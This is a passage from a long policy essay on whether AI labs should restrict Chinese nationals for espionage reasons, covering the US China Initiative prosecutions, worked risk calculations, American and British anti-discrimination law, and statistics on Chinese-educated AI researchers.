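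Federal court files do not generally record race, so Kim used names as a proxy and searched online when a name such as Lee or Park was ambiguous, according to MIT Technology Review. He also counted defendants as American citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign, so some of his "Asian Americans" may have been foreign citizens. Some of the gaps depend on very few people. The bail figures imply that judges refused bail to about nine defendants with Asian names and two with Western names.

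The study is also of limited use for judging the initiative, because most of its cases began before November 2018 and it leaves out the disclosure prosecutions. It found that people of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of defendants until around 2009, under President Obama, and a majority afterwards. The disparities therefore began before Sessions gave his speech.

The Justice Department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. But Kim found only 31 people charged with economic espionage in 24 years, compared with 245 charged with theft of trade secrets. Across both offences, 46 per cent of defendants allegedly stole for someone in China and 42 per cent for someone in the United States. Only 3 per cent of cases concerned secrets from academic or government research institutions, which Kim attributes to the pressure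 on academics to publish their findings.

### Three professors

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, was a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and making false statements, alleging that he hid a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology while he worked on NASA projects. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China. Prosecutors said Hu had deceived the agency into breaking that rule.

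At Hu's trial, the lead FBI agent testified that he had opened the investigation after a Google search suggested that Hu belonged to a Chinese talent programme. He admitted giving the university false information that linked Hu to the Chinese military. Agents had followed Hu and his son for nearly two years, and the lead agent had pressed Hu to spy on China for the United States. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had fired Hu but later gave him his job back.

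In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a naturalised American and mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with failing to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards in China, and with not reporting a Chinese bank account. The US attorney in Boston, Andrew Lelling, suggested that Chen had acted out of loyalty to China as well as greed. Prosecutors also pointed to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT replied that this money came from an agreement between the two institutions and was not for Chen personally. His arrest outraged his colleagues almost immediately, according to The Wire China.

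A year later, prosecutors dropped the case after Energy Department officials told them that the agency had not required Chen to disclose the posts and that knowing about them would not have changed its grant decision. Investigators could have asked those officials before arresting him. Chen went back to work, but Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump's Troubled 'China Initiative' After Failures, Criticism* (2022) quotes him saying, "I will never be the same Gang Chen again."

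Prosecutors had more evidence against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. A visiting scholar reported him to the FBI as a spy after quarrelling with him over credit for research and demanding $300,000 from him. Agents found no espionage, but they found that he had not told Kansas about a professorship at Fuzhou University in China. Prosecutors said he had claimed to be in Germany when he was working in Fuzhou. They charged him in August 2019, making him the first academic charged under the initiative.

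In April 2022 a jury convicted Tao of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. Judge Julie Robinson threw out the fraud convictions because he had done the research the US agencies paid for and had not cheated them of money. She sentenced him to time served for the false statement. In July 2024 a federal appeal court overturned that conviction too, by two votes to one. It held that his answer on a university form had not been material to any funding decision by the agencies.

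Hu and Tao had real links to Chinese universities, and their employers had reason to ask about those links. Prosecutors lost because they tried to treat an undisclosed job as fraud on the government, which is a different matter. Prosecutors never accused any of the three men of passing a secret to China.

Other academic cases ended in convictions. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Program and of tax offences. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, received 37 months in prison for false statements connected with a research fraud. Two researchers at an Ohio children's hospital, Li Chen and her husband Yu Zhou, admitted conspiring to steal trade secrets on the treatment of childhood diseases and sell them in China. Their case rested on the theft of research rather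 than on a disclosure form.

### Letters from the NIH

Far more scientists lost their jobs through a parallel inquiry than through prosecution. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about researchers it thought had hidden foreign grants or posts. Each university then investigated its own employee, knowing that the NIH could withhold money. These investigations had no jury and did not require proof of a crime.

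By June 2020, 54 scientists had resigned or lost their jobs, according to an article in Science that Kim cites. Science reported in 2023 that the NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. About four-fifths of the 246 were Asian, and about nine-tenths of the cases involved links with China. In most cases, universities had confirmed at least some breach of the rules. The NIH's concerns were therefore better founded than the failed prosecutions, but the breaches ranged from large secret grants to missing paperwork, and the totals count them all together.

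Lelling said the letters had created fear, and he approved, saying "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people take the problem seriously. Professors had good reason to be afraid, because the same undisclosed position could lead to a corrected form, a lost career or an indictment. Surveys have since found widespread anxiety among scientists of Chinese descent.

### Two agents of Chinese state security

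Xu Yanjun and Ji Chaoqun are the strongest examples for defenders of the initiative because both worked for the Ministry of State Security. Xu invited the GE Aviation engineer to lecture in Nanjing. The Department of Justice described him as the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

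Ji came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering. Xu's branch of the ministry, in Jiangsu province, recruited him and asked him for background reports on eight people in the United States. All were naturalised citizens born in mainland China or Taiwan, and most worked or had worked in science or technology, several for defence contractors. Ji bought the reports online and sent them to China in a file labelled as exam questions. He later joined the US Army Reserve and denied any contact with a foreign government. In September 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a Chinese agent and lying to the army, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. Xu and Ji returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

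Neither prosecution depended on the initiative. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 and the FBI arrested Ji that September, both before Sessions announced the programme. Ji went on trial after it had ended. The laws used against them also predated it. Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases since then, including the one against Linwei Ding.

Nobody has published a comparison showing how many cases the initiative added. Other investigations may have needed its extra staff and attention, especially company cases. Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans, was indicted three months after the launch and sentenced to 14 years in prison. But agents had probably started investigating her before the launch too, because three months is a short time for a complicated investigation.

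Ji's assignment is more relevant to AI labs than the disclosure cases are. His handlers wanted details of engineers of Chinese origin working in America, presumably to decide whom to approach. State security would need the same kind of information to find and pressure an engineer's relatives in China. The published case does not establish what the handlers planned to offer or threaten, or whether they ever contacted the eight people.

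### Why the department stopped

Matthew Olsen, who became head of the department's National Security Division in late 2021, ordered a review and, on 23 February 2022, announced the end of the programme. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that China was still the leading threat but that Russia, Iran and North Korea called for a broader approach. He also said that grouping cases under the initiative's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Academics had told him that the grant prosecutions were discouraging research.

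He also gave a security reason. A loss of trust could alienate "the very communities the PRC government targets as victims", and the department needs those people to report crimes.

Under Olsen's new rules, the division would supervise academic cases and look for evidence of intent, materiality and a connection to national or economic security. It could choose civil or administrative penalties instead of prosecution, and a researcher who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges. These tests might well have stopped the cases against Hu and Chen. But Michigan Public's *The Justice Department is ending its controversial China Initiative* (2022) reported that Olsen stood by the prosecutions already under way. Tao's trial began the next month.

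Olsen said his review had found no indication of bias, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). This finding deserves only modest weight. He described the review as "forward-looking", and its main question was whether the programme still suited the department's needs. He published no comparison of how prosecutors had treated different groups. A reviewer looking for decisions openly based on ancestry could also miss a general tendency to find Chinese connections more suspicious than others.

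Both critics and supporters of the initiative attacked Olsen over the decision to end it. Chinese for Affirmative Action, a civil rights group in San Francisco, said in its statement *CAA Responds to the DOJ's Decision to End the China Initiative* that the decision ignored the number of academics of Chinese descent whom prosecutors had singled out. Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked in effect why the department, if it had found no bias, was cancelling a useful programme to satisfy people who were wrong (Grassley, 2022). He complained that Olsen had held listening sessions with critics but, as far as he could tell, had not sought out supporters.

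Grassley had a point about the listening sessions, but he overstated what Olsen had conceded. In his speech, Olsen defended the department's motives but did not say that every criticism was unfounded or that no case had been a mistake. Grassley also relied on the 80 per cent figure and on the FBI's statement that it opened a new China-related case every 12 hours. At that rate, the FBI would open more than 2,000 cases in three years, while the initiative produced 77 public cases in about the same time. The two totals do not cover exactly the same things, and some investigations take many years or stay secret, but the number of cases the FBI opens is still a poor guide to the number of spies.

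The National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, made a better argument in *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative*. It said the department could have kept the programme and still pursued Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the wider threat did not explain the decision. That is true, and it leaves Olsen's case depending mainly on the loss of trust and the weak academic prosecutions. Both were good reasons to change how the department chose its cases, but weaker reasons to drop a focus on Chinese state espionage, which Olsen promised to continue anyway. David Laufman, a former head of the department's counterintelligence section, supported dropping what he called an "inflammatory moniker" while keeping the priority.

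### Attempts at revival

In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, named after the Chinese Communist Party. During the debate, the Democrat Jerrold Nadler called it a rehash of the failed China Initiative (Congressional Record, 2024). The Senate did not pass the bill.

Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, introduced another version in February 2025. U.S. Congress' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* again calls for a strategy on "nontraditional collectors, including researchers in labs". The House Judiciary Committee approved it 14 to 9 in March 2026, and it went onto the House calendar in June, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

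Supporters also tried to revive the programme through the department's budget. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the programme's policies. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the committee, said they were needed to counter technology theft. NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* reported that negotiators removed the instructions before final passage in January 2026, after 82 groups had backed a letter of protest. Chu and Hirono, two of the Democrats who opposed the plan, had pointed out that Congress rejected similar language in each of the two previous years. The committee's summary of the next year's plan, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, includes a promise to counter Chinese theft of research but does not mention the initiative.

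Some lawyers think the programme has returned without a name. Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a meeting in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that most of the investigations Fisher described had not led to charges. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports similar claims from immigration lawyers and activists. Lawyers and activists see the researchers who seek their help, so they are likely to notice an increase in investigations early but cannot measure it. Without charges, outsiders cannot check whether agents are following espionage leads or going back to old disclosure forms.

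### Evidence about compulsion

The convictions and acquittals in the disclosure cases provide almost no evidence about whether China coerces researchers. A professor could leave a post in Fuzhou off a disclosure form whether he had taken it for the salary or because officials had threatened his parents. Prosecutors had to prove that his answer was false and mattered to the agency, but they seldom needed to know why he had taken the post.

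The cases involving secrets or Chinese officials are more useful for judging the risk of compulsion. On the Justice Department's list of cases, the clearest example of threats against relatives is the Fox Hunt prosecution, which did not concern technology. The best-known technology cases involved money, job offers, flattery or grants, which is consistent with the wider court record.

Failed prosecutions of professors are also weak evidence of how a case against a lab employee would go. Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, argues that universities lack the proprietary culture usually central to espionage cases. AI labs do have that culture, since they keep their training methods secret and make staff sign confidentiality agreements. An employee who copied those methods for a Chinese company could therefore face an ordinary trade-secret charge, which would not depend on what the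 employee had disclosed on grant forms.

The initiative may have made compulsion harder to detect. FBI agents wanted Hu's help against China and ended up putting him on trial. His case would give the engineer from Hangzhou one more reason not to report her father's phone call. Olsen's rules gave some protection to a professor who corrected an old form, but no similar protection to someone who reported a threat.

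## Is nationality a fair and lawful test of risk?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a lab could gain by excluding Chinese nationals, and who would bear the cost. Suppose the lab has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of them Chinese nationals. If everyone stayed, 1 in 100 of the Chinese nationals would pass on secrets for one reason or another, and so would 1 in 1,000 of the other staff. The expected numbers of leakers in the two groups are:

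200 × 0.01 = 2.0, and 800 × 0.001 = 0.8

Excluding the 200 would remove 2.0 of the expected 2.8 leakers, or about 71 per cent of the risk, which supports exclusion. But it would also shut out 198 people who would never have leaked, or 99 per cent of the group, which counts against it.

The results depend on the rate assumed for Chinese nationals. In this table, the rate for everyone else stays at 1 in 1,000.

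| Rate among Chinese nationals | Expected leakers among them | Share of risk removed | Innocent share of those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 93% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 71% | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.4 | 33% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 99.9% |

The bottom row shows the case where Chinese nationals are no more likely to leak than anyone else. The rule still removes 20 per cent of the risk, but only because it removes 20 per cent of the staff. Excluding any other 200 people would remove just as much. Nobody has measured the true leak rates, but even at those assumed in the top row, 19 out of every 20 people excluded are innocent.

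The lab would also have to replace the 200 staff. If the new staff leak at the lower rate, they add 0.2 expected leakers, so the total falls from 2.8 to 1.0, a reduction of 64 per cent instead of 71 per cent.

A foreign intelligence service would try to replace the sources it lost. If it replaced half of them by recruiting other employees, the total would rise to 2.0, only 29 per cent lower than before the lab excluded anyone. If it replaced all of them, the total would be 3.0, slightly higher than before the exclusion.

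How far the service could do this depends on its methods. It can offer money to an employee of any nationality, but it cannot threaten the parents of someone whose family has always lived in Ohio. Excluding people by nationality therefore works better against compulsion than against bribery, but in the published technology cases money and ambition have motivated people much more often than threats.

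The reduction matters less if a single leak is enough to reveal a training method. If employees act independently, the chance of at least one leaker is 94 per cent on the original numbers. It is still 63 per cent after the lab excludes and replaces the 200, even if the foreign service recruits nobody new.

### The case for using nationality

The best argument for using nationality is that it indicates how exposed a person is to coercion by a state, without implying anything about their character. The engineer from Hangzhou may be as honest as her colleagues, but the Chinese government can give her orders under its own law, refuse to renew her passport and stop her from leaving the next time she visits. People accept quarantine on similar grounds, since it restricts those who may have caught a disease without blaming them.

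A lab can also check nationality easily by looking at a passport, but it cannot see whether officials have visited an engineer's family in Hangzhou, and the engineer may be too frightened to mention it.

Excluding a researcher might even protect her, because officers have little reason to threaten the parents of someone who has no access to anything they want. But this only works if the officers know she has lost her access. She might also prefer to take the risk and keep her job.

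Supporters can also point to US security clearances. Access to classified information normally requires citizenship, and investigators then ask about relatives, property and contacts abroad. Just Security lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors in the government's guidelines, known as SEAD-4. Under these guidelines, officials consider which country an applicant's relatives live in and whether its government could use them to put pressure on the applicant, so someone can fail without having done anything wrong.

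The clearance precedent only partly supports a ban. Officials decide clearances person by person, and an applicant can argue that a particular tie is harmless. Once an applicant meets the citizenship requirement, officials ask about parents and property. Those questions would identify an American with close family in Hangzhou, whom a passport rule would miss. The clearance system is a better model for asking staff about their ties than for excluding everyone with a Chinese passport.

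The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that because of Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, the only prudent course is to treat all PRC citizens as potential intelligence collectors. But Article 7 does not clearly require anyone to steal, and any employee of any nationality is a potential spy. To decide whom to exclude, a lab would need some idea of how likely each group is to spy, which a statute cannot provide.

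### The case against

Nearly all the harm from a nationality rule falls on the 198 who have done nothing wrong, and good conduct would not exempt them. Other group-based rules are easier to accept because they do less harm. Young drivers pay more for insurance because of other young drivers' accidents, but they lose only money, and only for a few years. Losing a place at one of the few leading labs could change a researcher's whole career. A lab could reduce the harm by moving people to other projects on the same pay, though they would still know that their employer had stopped trusting them.

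Suspicion based on nationality also tends to spread to ethnicity and background, because colleagues notice names, faces and accents before they see anyone's passport. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr N Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024) describes a British example. In August 2022 Mr Narli, an engineer with British and Turkish nationality, began work on a submarine project at the defence company Babcock. A colleague said she recognised him from an earlier job and claimed that he had been dismissed from it, which he denied. Two managers noticed on his CV that he had studied in Turkey. This led one of them to ask the security team about his nationality, although he was British and so met the contract's nationality requirement. The company ended his engagement three days after he started.

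The rule could also stop people from reporting pressure. A lab that kept some Chinese nationals in less sensitive jobs would still want them to report it if officers contacted their families. Suppose half of those under pressure would normally report it, but only a quarter would after seeing colleagues lose access because of their passports. The share of cases the lab missed would then rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

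A rule against Chinese nationals also misses people of other nationalities who spy for money, such as Peter Williams and Ahmad Abouammo. It could make such people harder to catch if managers watched other staff less closely as a result. In the worked example, if the leak rate among the remaining staff doubled to 2 in 1,000, the lab would lose more than half the benefit of excluding and replacing the 200.

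These objections are strong against a ban but weaker against treating a Chinese passport as one reason to ask about relatives and travel, because a wrongly suspected employee would then have to answer questions rather than lose a career. Even so, the lab would get more useful answers by asking everyone with the same access.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Labs can also make the opposite mistake and treat any worry about Chinese espionage as prejudice. Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that this happened to him at OpenAI (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

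In 2023, he said, he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He said that someone in the department told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

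OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. By his account, the company said he had leaked a document by sharing it with three outside researchers, and told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the earlier warning. He conceded that he had not always been diplomatic.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that a company spokesperson said the concerns he raised internally and with the board were not why he lost his job. This statement disputes his account of the dismissal but does not address the alleged remark about racism.

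The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, called it totally absurd to describe the memo as racist. Zvi is right if Aschenbrenner described the memo accurately, because a company can protect its files from a foreign government without suspecting any of its Chinese staff. A proposal to treat those staff differently would raise a harder question, but Aschenbrenner did not say the memo made one. His account is the only public evidence of the remark, and he had fallen out with the company by the time he gave it.

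### What American law forbids

The main American law on the subject is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, an employer may not refuse to hire people, dismiss them or treat them worse in the terms of their work because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employee need only show that national origin was a motivating factor in the decision, even if the employer had other reasons.

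Title VII bars employers from discriminating by national origin, which is not the same as citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), a clothing company had rejected Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living in Texas, because it hired only American citizens. The Supreme Court held that Title VII did not forbid this. The company was plainly willing to hire people of Mexican origin, who made up more than 96 per cent of its workforce in San Antonio. But the court added that a citizenship rule would be unlawful if it had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

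A lab that excluded only Chinese citizens would be in a weaker position than Farah, because it would accept Canadians and Indians while rejecting citizens of one country, nearly all of whom have their national origin there. The lab could reply that it objected to Beijing's legal power over Chinese citizens and would hire Americans of Chinese origin. The Supreme Court has not decided between these arguments.

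Title VII contains a narrow national security exception. An employer may refuse to hire or may dismiss someone who fails to meet a security requirement for the job or the premises, but only if the requirement comes from a government security programme that operates under a federal statute or a presidential order. A lab doing classified work for the Pentagon could therefore turn away an engineer who lacked the necessary clearance, but a lab could not use the exception because it had decided for itself that Chinese staff were too risky.

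Business necessity can justify a neutral rule that happens to affect one group more, such as a ban on working while abroad, but Title VII expressly rules it out as a defence to intentional discrimination. A separate exception covers jobs that genuinely require a particular national origin, but courts interpret such exceptions strictly.

In 1986, Congress partly filled the gap left by *Espinoza*. Under the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, employers with more than three employees may not discriminate against "protected individuals" by citizenship status when hiring, firing or recruiting for a fee. Protected individuals are American citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and most people who recently became permanent residents. Someone on an H-1B or other temporary work visa is not protected, so under this law a lab can reject them for not being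 American. Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination still covers visa holders, and some federal courts have also let non-citizens sue private employers under a civil rights law passed soon after the Civil War.

Permanent residents lose the 1986 law's protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which normally happens after five years of permanent residence. The engineer might hesitate to apply because she would lose her Chinese nationality and perhaps find it harder to visit her parents. If she missed that deadline, a lab could refuse to hire her because she was not a citizen, and it would not break this law, although export law would still treat her like an American.

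The 1986 law is also narrower than Title VII, because it applies to hiring and firing but not to day-to-day assignments. If the engineer's current lab moved her off unreleased models because of her passport, she would probably have to rely on Title VII and argue that the lab had really acted on her national origin.

Employers may discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab could rely on this exception if, for example, a defence contract reserved certain work for American citizens. An employer may also prefer an American citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but a lab would struggle to prove that two researchers were equally qualified.

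The fines are small for a company of this size. The statute sets them at $250 to $2,000 per person for a first violation, though the government has since raised the amounts for inflation. Back pay at an AI researcher's salary could cost much more.

### Employers that misread the export rules

U.S. export controls contain no hiring requirements, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains. Many employers have nevertheless restricted jobs by citizenship because they believed the controls required it. Under the controls, a company may need a licence before it shares certain technology with a foreign person, even inside the United States. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum can receive controlled technology on the same terms as citizens.

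General Motors got this wrong in its checks on new staff. In April 2023, it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claims (Reed Smith, *DOJ warns employers not to discriminate*). It also had to stop requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment (National Law Review, *DOJ issues guidance avoiding immigration-related discrimination*). An employer does not need that passport for export compliance, because it needs no export licence for a permanent resident from any country. A lab that asked the engineer for hers would be collecting information that it did not need for compliance and could use to discriminate against her.

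The department brought a larger case against SpaceX in August 2023. It alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider them. According to the department's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*, SpaceX had wrongly claimed it could hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX denied wrongdoing.

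No judge ruled on the merits of the case. In November 2023 a federal court in Texas halted it while SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the administrative judges assigned to hear it (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*, 2025). In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the Justice Department asked to drop the case in a way that would bar it from bringing the charges again (Axios, *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX*, 2025). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had backed Trump's campaign and was then working for the administration (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations*).

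The withdrawal did not change the law, and the department's reading of the export rules is sound. But the withdrawal suggests that a lab excluding Chinese nationals, citing national security, might face less risk from this administration than from a lawsuit by an employee.

Employers have one lawful way to avoid hiring people who need licences. They are not obliged to apply for licences and may adopt a policy of never doing so for any employee, according to *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024), a guide by the American law firm Covington. But a lab that sought licences for its British and Indian staff and not for its Chinese staff would risk a claim of national-origin discrimination, unless it could show that the government would have refused the Chinese applications anyway. Most leading labs recruit too widely to want a policy of never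 seeking licences.

### What British law allows

British law gives nationality stronger protection than American law does. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so rejecting someone for being a Chinese citizen counts as direct race discrimination. An employer generally cannot defend it by showing a good business reason, and must show that one of the Act's exceptions applies.

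Under section 192, an employer does not break the Act by taking proportionate measures to safeguard national security. Unlike the American exception, this does not depend on a government security programme, so a London lab with no government contracts could try to rely on it. The lab would have to convince a tribunal that protecting its models was a matter of national security as well as commercial interest, and that a less discriminatory measure would not have been enough.

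The Narli case shows how demanding that can be. Babcock's contract barred anyone who was "not a UK National" from certain information and areas. Its managers thought this excluded dual nationals and told the tribunal they had ended Narli's engagement for that reason. The tribunal accepted that the managers were trying to protect national security. But it found that the contract required only British nationality, which Narli had, and that the company had gone further than the Ministry of Defence asked.

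The company could also have asked its customer what the clause meant or sought permission to keep Narli, which would probably have taken two or three weeks. The tribunal therefore found the company's action disproportionate and ruled that it had unlawfully discriminated against him.

Babcock argued that its reading had to be right because otherwise British-Russian or British-Chinese dual nationals could see the documents. The tribunal was not persuaded, and pointed out that under that reading a British-Russian dual national could qualify by giving up Russian nationality just before starting work. The company had offered no evidence that dual nationals were a greater risk than people with only British nationality. Staff also needed security clearance, so nationality was not the only safeguard.

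Babcock failed to establish two other exceptions for the same reason. An employer can sometimes require a particular nationality as a genuine requirement of the job, if that is proportionate. It can also discriminate by nationality to comply with a condition set by a government minister, and the Act does not require this to be proportionate. The tribunal accepted that the ministry's conditions could bind a subcontractor through a chain of contracts, but no condition required Babcock to remove him. If the British government wanted labs to exclude Chinese nationals from certain work, imposing such a condition would be legally much safer for the labs than leaving them to act alone.

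A later case looks closer to an AI lab's situation. In 2023 Tianlin Xu, a Chinese scientist, applied to lead AI research at Binary AI, a start-up that looks for hidden weaknesses in software. The company's contract with a Ministry of Defence agency required staff to pass security checks. McCulloch (2025) reports in *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal* that defence officials advised the company's director, James Patrick-Evans, against hiring a Chinese national. He then emailed Xu that he was rejecting her "on the sole basis of your nationality".

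Xu's claims of direct and indirect race discrimination both failed, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Ms T Xu v Binary.ai Ltd and James Patrick-Evans* (2025). Despite the email, the judge found that she had not been turned down because of her nationality. A British candidate with more relevant experience had accepted the job, and Xu agreed under questioning that he was at least as good as she was. She also said she would not have applied if she had known the job required clearance.

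News reports presented the ruling as much broader than this. McCulloch's report opens by stating that refusing to employ Chinese nationals in sensitive security jobs is not discrimination, and NTD's *Rejecting Chinese From Security Jobs Not Racist, UK Tribunal Rules* makes a similar claim. The judge did distinguish nationality from ethnicity, and said that people of Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean ethnicity would not necessarily be barred from such work. But Xu lost mainly because someone else was the better candidate. A lab that rejected its best applicant for being Chinese, when the job required no security clearance, could not safely rely on her case. Neither ruling binds other tribunals.

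A claimant in a discrimination case may not be allowed to see the government's evidence. In *Home Office v Shah*, a claim over security clearance, the government gave its national security reasons in a closed document. The claimant could not read it, though specially appointed lawyers could do so on the claimant's behalf.

### What a lab may ask a candidate

An American lab can ask every applicant whether they have the legal right to work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information for Employers About Citizenship Status Discrimination* advises against asking for more detail about citizenship or immigration status unless a legal requirement limits the job to people of a particular status. A rejected applicant may believe the answer affected the decision even if it didn't. Like SpaceX's policy, a job advertisement that says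 "Only U.S. Citizens or Green Card Holders" is risky because it excludes refugees and people with asylum.

If a job involves controlled technology, the lab may ask for proof of status to find out whether it needs a licence. The department recommends asking only for these jobs, explaining why, and keeping the check separate from the form that every new employee completes to prove their right to work. For that form, employees may choose which accepted documents to show, and an employer may not insist on a passport.

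In April 2026, senators asked nine companies how many PRC nationals they employed, which is information that many employers avoid collecting. A lab could probably gather it lawfully, because the department's guidance is that asking about citizenship for purposes unrelated to recruitment, hiring or firing is unlikely to break the 1986 law. The legal danger would come if managers later used the list to decide whom to promote or remove from a project.

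Questions about conduct and ties are safer if the lab asks everyone with the same access. It could ask the engineer and her American colleagues alike about outside jobs, foreign funding, planned travel and contact with foreign officials. If it asked only the Chinese staff, or treated the same answer more harshly when it came from them, it would be discriminating again. US arms-export rules offer some precedent. As Just Security explains, certain companies may give foreign employees access to controlled military data after screening them for "substantive contacts" such as regular travel to particular countries or continuing business ties there. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee under that provision.

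British employers must check that new staff have the right to work, and they can ask about nationality when a job needs security clearance. The forms Narli filled in at Babcock asked for his nationality at birth as well as his current one. Asking was lawful, but Babcock used his answer unlawfully.

California law complicates background checks at the leading labs, most of which are based there. A lab that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character or connections must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security suggests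 a narrow federal exemption for the most sensitive AI jobs, or leaving the secret part of the check to the government, which would then give the lab only a recommendation. Either change would make it easier to investigate a candidate with dangerous ties, but harder for someone like the engineer to discover and correct a mistake about her family.

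## What would be lost if Chinese researchers left or were kept out?

Just Security notes that the leading labs' figures for how many of their researchers are Chinese citizens are not public, so people who want to show how much American AI depends on Chinese staff use counts of authors at academic conferences. In the best-known count, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China.

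### What the 38 per cent measures

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) sampled researchers who had papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and recorded where they had studied and now worked. The conference had accepted about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo was a think tank within the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. Of the researchers at American universities and companies, 38 per cent had a first degree from China and 37 per cent had one from the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. In 2019 the Chinese share was 27 per cent.

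Later articles often change what the count measured. ITIF (2025) describes the 27 per cent simply as researchers "from China". Just Security gives 38 per cent as the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences, wherever they worked, and says that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. These numbers match an unsigned "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is not a reliable source. MacroPolo has closed, and a notice above its *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* says the archived website will carry no new work. Version 3.0 also conflicts with the original data. It says that 16 per cent of top China-educated researchers worked in China in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give 37 per cent.

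The original shares allow a better estimate. In 2022, 42 per cent of the sampled authors worked at American institutions and 47 per cent had studied in China. The proportion of China-educated authors who worked in the United States was therefore about:

0.38 × 0.42 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.34

The same calculation for 2019 gives 55 per cent, close to the 56 per cent that Sheehan and Zhuang report. The proportion fell from more than half to about a third in three years. The number of China-educated researchers at American institutions probably didn't fall, because they made up about 16 per cent of all authors in both years, and the conference accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022. Most of the additional Chinese researchers worked in China.

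MacroPolo (2019) used the country of a researcher's first degree only as a "first proxy" for origin, and it does not establish citizenship. Some graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing have since become Americans, while a Chinese citizen who went to university in Toronto at 18 counts as Canadian. A ban on Chinese nationals would probably remove less than 38 per cent of top researchers, since those who settled in America long ago have had time to naturalise. Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to the labs, which keep much of their research secret.

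### Who has stayed and who no longer comes

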